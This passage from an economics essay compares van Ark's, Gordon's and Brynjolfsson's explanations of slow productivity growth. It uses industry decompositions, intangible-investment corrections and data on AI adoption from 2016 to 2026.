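In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". As Ma reported, his evidence was that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had still grown at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more than the earlier estimate implied. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He cautioned that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm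 a trend.

The economist Jason Furman came to agree with him that the figures reflected a boost from AI, according to Imas. But Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

The faster growth looks real, but it began too early to fit Brynjolfsson's account fully. Marketplace reported the same 2.7 percent growth for 2024, based on the data then available. Syverson dates the acceleration to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. He thinks this is evidence against AI being the only initial cause, and notes that Americans were also changing jobs and starting businesses more often after the pandemic. AI could be contributing now, which he finds more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

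The J-curve also raises a difficulty for the harvest claim. If firms were still retraining people and redesigning work around generative AI in 2025, and doing more of it each year, measured growth should have been lower than actual growth. Daniel Rock, the third author of the J-curve paper, told McAfee that the gains now visible probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up. Rock, McAfee and Brynjolfsson founded a company together. Rock's explanation would resolve the difficulty, but it would also mean that the 2025 figures reveal little about generative AI. It fits fairly well with van Ark's view of one long revolution that is absorbed slowly, though neither man makes the connection.

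Rock's answer also shows that the J-curve can explain both slow and fast growth, a weakness it shares with van Ark's explanation. Slow growth can be read as the dip and fast growth as the harvest, and a harvest that comes too soon can be attributed to an earlier technology. Syverson acknowledges part of this when he writes that persistently slow growth alongside wide adoption would not show that AI was having no effect. He says the period of understatement can last well beyond a decade.

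By June 2026 Martin Baily, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, was more cautious. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, he, Byrne and colleagues still expect a "noteworthy" increase in labour productivity, but they give no figure and say the range of plausible sizes and dates is wide. They are hopeful because generative AI looks like a general purpose technology and also makes research more efficient. But they note that the productivity surge from computing came some fifty years after the transistor was invented. They also cite Timothy Bresnahan's finding that firms adopted earlier AI mainly where they had little need to reorganise, for example because they had been digital from the start.

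The last caution from Baily, Byrne and colleagues is the closest to van Ark's view. They warn that the gains from machine learning and other recent software are already part of the productivity trend and may be fading. If they are, generative AI would have to match them just to keep growth where it is. Van Ark's treatment of computing as a single technology leads to the same worry, although Baily, Byrne and colleagues do not attribute it to him.

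Comparing sectors is a more direct way to look for AI's influence. Syverson compared each sector's AI adoption in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, which improved a great deal while using little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles, though Syverson admits that dropping a case that doesn't fit puts him on "thin statistical ice".

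Stephen Brown of Capital Economics found a stronger sign in the information and communication technology industries, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He concluded that AI was already making a large contribution to productivity growth. Van Ark would probably be less impressed, because he expects gains to be concentrated in the industries that make digital technology until deployment begins.

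## What van Ark's data show

Van Ark and his co-authors have looked for this concentration since 2016 by measuring how much each part of the economy adds to national productivity growth. Their main comparisons end in 2019 or earlier, too early to show the effects of generative AI, but they cover the slowdown that Gordon, Brynjolfsson and van Ark are all trying to explain.

### How the industries add up

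In their 2019 study, van Ark and colleagues sorted 29 industries into digital producers, more intensive digital users and less intensive digital users. Digital producers make electrical and optical equipment or provide publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and IT services. The study divided the remaining industries using a classification from the OECD, a research organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD ranks industries by their spending on digital equipment, software and services, their use of robots, their share of IT specialists and their online sales. Retail, finance, business services and carmaking count as more intensive users, while farming, construction, hotels and health care count as less intensive ones.

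A group's contribution to national growth is its share of the economy multiplied by the growth of its output per hour. In 2013–2017 digital producers made up 8.2 percent of US GDP and contributed 0.49 percentage points a year, so their output per hour must have grown by about 6 percent a year:

**0.082 × 6.0 = 0.49**

Total US productivity growth was 0.57 percent a year. The other 92 percent of the economy therefore contributed only 0.08 points, so its productivity grew by less than 0.1 percent a year.

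This method cannot show differences between firms in the same industry, though van Ark's argument is partly about leading and lagging firms. An industry with a few excellent firms and many poor ones can have the same average as one where every firm is mediocre. Van Ark and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the study of firms to others.

### Did the heaviest users slow down most?

In his 2016 article, van Ark found that the half of industries that used digital technology most intensively accounted for most of the productivity slowdown after 2007. Their share was 60 percent in the United States, 66 percent in Germany and 54 percent in Britain, according to his figures as quoted in Conversable Economist (2017). He took this as a sign that firms were struggling to absorb the technology.

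The result fits van Ark's explanation, but it also fits Gordon's and Brynjolfsson's. If the gains from computers were largely over by 2004, as Gordon argues, growth should have fallen most in the industries that had gained most from them. If Brynjolfsson is right, the industries that used computers most were also investing most in new processes. Statisticians do not count that investment, so measured growth should have fallen most in those industries too.

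The finding also depends on which years are compared. The 2019 study's figures allow one to calculate the intensive users' share of the slowdown for two pairs of periods.

| Intensive users' share of the slowdown | 1996–2006 to 2007–2017 | 2003–2007 to 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81% | 43% |
| European Union (19 countries) | 45% | 83% |

The second comparison leaves out the financial crisis and the years just after it, and it reverses the positions of the United States and Europe. Intensive users clearly slowed down in both places, but it is much less certain that they were the main cause.

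### American producers and European users

The 2019 study's best-known result is a contrast between the two economies in 2013–2017.

| Contribution to growth, points a year | Digital producers | Intensive users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003–2007 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.71 |
| United States, 2013–2017 | 0.49 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.57 |
| European Union, 2003–2007 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.17 |
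| European Union, 2013–2017 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.87 |

In the United States, nearly all the growth came from the industries that make digital technology. European growth was faster and came mostly from the industries that use digital technology. Britain was an extreme case, where industries that use it intensively contributed 0.66 of the 0.81 points of growth.

In van Ark's terms, the United States looks like an economy in the installation phase, and Europe like one approaching deployment. Van Ark and colleagues saw signs of improvement among Europe's intensive users and wrote that these users' contribution was only slightly below its 2003–2007 level. By their own figures, it was more than a third lower, at 0.45 points, compared with 0.70. The contribution had improved only relative to the 2007–2017 average, which includes the crisis.

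The order of events is also a problem for van Ark's account. American firms had adopted computers earlier than European firms and used them better, so one would expect them to reach deployment first. Van Ark and colleagues suggest that European users may have benefited from the products of American digital companies, but those products were also on sale in the United States.

Gordon could easily accept the American figures, since they show an economy that was getting better at making computers and software but gaining little from using them. The European figures fit his view less well, though growth of 0.87 percent is modest. The J-curve could explain the difference if American firms had been increasing their uncounted investment faster than European firms, but the 2019 study did not measure this.

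Van Ark and colleagues also used a Harberger diagram, a chart that orders industries by their productivity growth to show how much of the economy shares in it. The diagram is close to a direct test of whether growth is "mushroom" or "yeasty". In the United States, industries with rising productivity produced 78 percent of value added in 2003–2007 but only 45 percent in 2013–2017. In the EU, the share rose from 55 to 73 percent.

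Over longer periods, however, the American result disappears. Industries with rising productivity produced 79 percent of US value added in 1996–2006 and 86 percent in 2007–2017, even though total growth fell by more than half. The measure counts an industry that improves by 0.1 percent a year the same as one that improves by 5 percent. Growth can therefore be widespread but weak, and van Ark's explanation does not cover that case. Gordon's does, because he expects small improvements to continue after the great ones run out.

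### The comparison for 2011–2019

Van Ark's 2021 article reported the same contrast between American producers and European users. It added that Britain had a fairly large number of less intensive users whose productivity was falling. In 2022, in *Productivity and the Pandemic*, van Ark and Fleming presented a longer comparison from de Vries, Erumban and van Ark (2021).

This comparison leaves out the effect of people moving between industries, which distorted the pandemic figures. In Britain, output per hour rose by 0.2 percent in 2020, but within industries it fell by 1.9 percent.

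| Growth within industries, 2011–2019, points a year | Digital producers | Intensive users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| France | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| United Kingdom | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Van Ark and Fleming wrote that most of the US growth came from digital producers. In these figures, digital producers contributed a little under half, and intensive users contributed just as much. In another table in the same paper by de Vries and colleagues, US intensive users contributed 0.3 points and other users also contributed 0.3. Either figure for intensive users is far above the 0.11 points in the 2019 study. The two studies differ in the years they cover, the age of their data and how they add up industries, and together these differences are enough to change the result from a near-collapse to moderate growth.

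Later revisions could change these results again. Estimates of US business productivity growth in the 2010s have risen from about 1.1 to about 1.5 percent a year since Gordon made his bet. These estimates cover a slightly different part of the economy from van Ark's, but the revision is more than three times the contribution that van Ark and colleagues first found for American intensive users. The 2011–2019 figures do little to help choose between the three views, but they weaken the claim that the American gains were confined to digital producers, which was the clearest sign of an installation phase.

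### An attempt to measure absorption

In 2019 van Ark and colleagues also tried to measure something closer to absorption. The Conference Board had scored more than 700 occupations on twelve abilities that help with innovation, such as creativity, decision-making and handling mistakes. Sales managers scored higher than physicists because they bring customers' views into product development. Van Ark and colleagues applied these scores to the mix of jobs in each industry to see whether its workforce had become better suited to innovation.

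Between 2007 and 2017, industries accounting for 59 percent of hours worked in the United States and about 55 percent in Britain improved both their score and their productivity. They included many intensive digital users. Van Ark and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether better skills caused the growth. The growth could also have allowed industries to hire more specialists.

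Another weakness of the scores as a measure of absorption is that they change only when an industry's mix of occupations changes. If insurers retrain their claims handlers and redesign the handlers' work around new software, but the job titles stay the same, the industry's score does not change. That kind of reorganization is central to van Ark's explanation.

### Does uncounted investment explain the slowdown?

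The best evidence on the J-curve comes from van Ark, de Vries and Erumban's *Are Intangibles Running out of Steam?* (2024), which compares 1996–2007 with 2011–2019 in nine EU countries, Britain and the United States. Van Ark and his colleagues comment directly on Brynjolfsson's theory, writing that the J-curve has "formalised" their idea that the gains come only after an installation phase. In that passage they describe the J-curve as a delay between investment and results, and do not mention that it is also a theory of errors in the statistics.

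Their data still allow a partial test of those errors. National accounts already count software and research as investment. The 2024 study adds kinds of investment that the accounts leave out, including training, branding, financial product design and better organisation. It counts this spending as output when firms invest and as capital afterwards, which is broadly the correction that the J-curve implies.

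The correction changes the growth figures in the direction Brynjolfsson would expect. In the United States, real investment of the uncounted kinds grew by 3.1 percent a year in the first period and 5.0 percent in the second, so the official figures understated growth more in the later years. Growth in this investment also sped up in Britain, from 4.0 to 4.8 percent a year, but stayed at 2.6 percent in the EU.

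But the effect is small.

| Slowdown in labour productivity growth, points a year | Without the extra investment | With it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (9 countries) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| United States | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Uncounted investment explains about 15 percent of the American slowdown and slightly less of the British one. After the correction, growth in the United States still fell from 2.8 to 1.2 percent a year. Van Ark and colleagues broke down what remained:

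| Part of the slowdown, points a year | EU (9) | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less growth in physical capital per hour | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Less growth in intangible capital per hour | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Less improvement in workers' skills | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lower TFP growth | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A negative number means the item partly offset the slowdown. Rounding affects some sums. TFP accounts for about half of the slowdown in Britain and the United States, even after the study counts the missing investment.

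These findings support the J-curve as a real source of error but weaken it as the main explanation of the slowdown. They do not rule out a larger effect, because the study estimates intangible capital from what firms spend, whereas Brynjolfsson and his coauthors inferred it from share prices and found much more. *Unveiling the J-curve*, by Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, reports the pattern in individual firms, using Belgian data on transactions between businesses. The pattern can exist in many firms and still explain little of a national slowdown, particularly if the firms are at different points on the curve.

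Gordon would predict the large remaining fall in TFP growth. Van Ark and colleagues mention the possibility that "ideas are getting harder to find", but they also list poor diffusion and a lack of skills. Either a shortage of good inventions or a failure to use them would lower TFP in the same way.

The fall in physical investment accounts for 34 percent of the American slowdown, compared with 4 percent for intangible capital. In Britain the stock of computer and telecommunications hardware grew by 11.8 percent a year before the crisis and then stopped growing. Some of this may reflect a move from owning computers to renting cloud services, but investment in other machinery and buildings also contributed less. Van Ark treats slow renewal of the capital stock as one sign of an installation phase, though weak demand after the crisis could also have caused it.

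In their 2024 study, van Ark and colleagues also looked for evidence that combining different kinds of capital raises TFP, as it should if computers raise productivity only when firms reorganise. In the EU, TFP tended to grow faster in industries that were adding both computer hardware and the organisational kinds of intangible capital. The same was true of the United States in 2011–2019, but before the crisis the relationship there was negative. In Britain there was no clear relationship in either period. Van Ark and colleagues call the results preliminary and warn that their method may understate the effect of capital. The results give only weak support to van Ark's emphasis on absorption.

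### Trouble among the leaders

In the same paper, van Ark and colleagues tested their theory of time lags. They divided industries by how much they invested in intangible capital, treating the heavier investors as early adopters. If slow diffusion were the main cause of the slowdown, late adopters should have been the main source of it.

They found the reverse. In the United States the heavier investors accounted for 1.0 point of the slowdown and the others for 0.6. In Britain the figures were 1.5 and 0.5, and in the EU 0.3 and 0.1. Van Ark and colleagues concluded that the slowdown was "not just a matter of lagging industries". They suggested that the high initial cost of new technology may have concentrated it in a few firms and slowed its spread. Van Ark had read a similar result differently in 2016, when he took the slowdown among heavy users as evidence of difficulty absorbing technology.

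The finding damages his theory less than it first appears to, because the heavier investors had more growth to lose. In the United States their contribution fell by half, from 2.0 to 1.0 points, while that of the other industries fell by more than three-quarters, from 0.9 to 0.2. In Britain both groups lost about two-thirds of their growth or slightly more. The EU was the only one of the three where the heavier investors clearly lost a larger share.

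The results may also depend on how the industries are grouped. Retail and wholesale trade counts as an intensive digital user in the 2019 study but as a light investor in intangibles in the 2024 one. Chemicals and pharmaceuticals moved from the lower group to the higher one. Trade is a very large sector, and it was one of two that provided most of the American intensive users' gains in 2013–2017, so whether American leaders or laggards appear to do better depends partly on which group includes it.

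### The revivals van Ark expected

Van Ark's expectations are another way to judge his theory, since he and his colleagues were reading these data as they appeared. In the Financial Times in 2018, he argued that missing a revival was a bigger risk than overstating one. In the same year, van Ark, de Vries and Jäger (2018), in *Is Europe's Productivity Glass Half Full or Half Empty?*, expected productivity to grow by 1.4 percent in Germany, 1.0 percent in Spain and 0.5 percent in Italy. The Conference Board's April 2019 database put growth in output per hour that year at zero in Germany and −0.2 percent in both Spain and Italy. Van Ark and his colleagues thought growth might still improve significantly in only one large country, France, but it slowed there from 1.3 to 0.6 percent.

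The "possible tipping point" of 2019 was a claim about long-term structure, so growth over several later years is a fairer test of it than growth in a single year. The St. Louis Fed reports that euro-area output per hour grew 30 percent between 1995 and 2025, and van Ark's data imply growth of about 22 percent up to 2017. If the two sources are comparable, output per hour grew about 0.8 percent a year in 2018–2025, almost the same as in 2013–2017. On this rough comparison, Europe does not seem to have reached a tipping point.

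In August 2021, de Vries and colleagues published projections that were more specific than the hopes for a post-pandemic revival in van Ark's article earlier that year. They projected annual growth in 2020–2030 of 1.8 percent in the United States, up from 0.7 percent in the previous decade, but only 0.9 percent in France and 0.6 percent in Britain. By April 2023, van Ark, de Vries and Erumban (2023) interpreted the latest preliminary figures as a return to trend. Their slides, *Are intangibles running out of steam?*, present an early version of the research in the 2024 paper, which opens by describing the growth of the past two decades as the slowest since the Second World War.

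The American projection has done well so far, with growth of about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. But this growth creates a problem for the 2019 analysis. In that analysis, signs of wider digital gains had appeared in Europe, while American users had seemed to be stagnating, yet the American economy was the one that then sped up. Either those signs were poor predictors of growth, or something other than the gradual spread of digital technology caused the American acceleration. The projection attributed the American improvement mainly to more capital per worker, so it did not depend on wider absorption of digital technology.

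### AI use since 2017

Van Ark and Fleming's figure of 6.6 percent of US firms using AI in 2017 is now out of date. The 2024 paper cites 6 percent for 2018 and says that official US Census Bureau data showed little change by late 2023. At that point, van Ark could reasonably argue that AI had not raised productivity because so few firms had adopted it.

The 2026 executive survey that Inklaar cites rebuts most of that argument, at least for the kind of firm surveyed. Nearly 70 percent of the firms used AI, but fewer than 20 percent of all firms reported any effect on productivity or employment, so at least about seven in ten users reported none.

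That could mean that firms are absorbing the technology slowly, as van Ark would argue, or that the technology is weak, as Gordon would. Brynjolfsson could reply that firms are still building new processes whose value does not appear in their accounts. The survey could help separate these explanations if it also asked how each firm had changed its work. Van Ark's theory predicts that most firms reporting gains would have retrained staff and redesigned jobs, and that firms that had only bought the software would report few gains.
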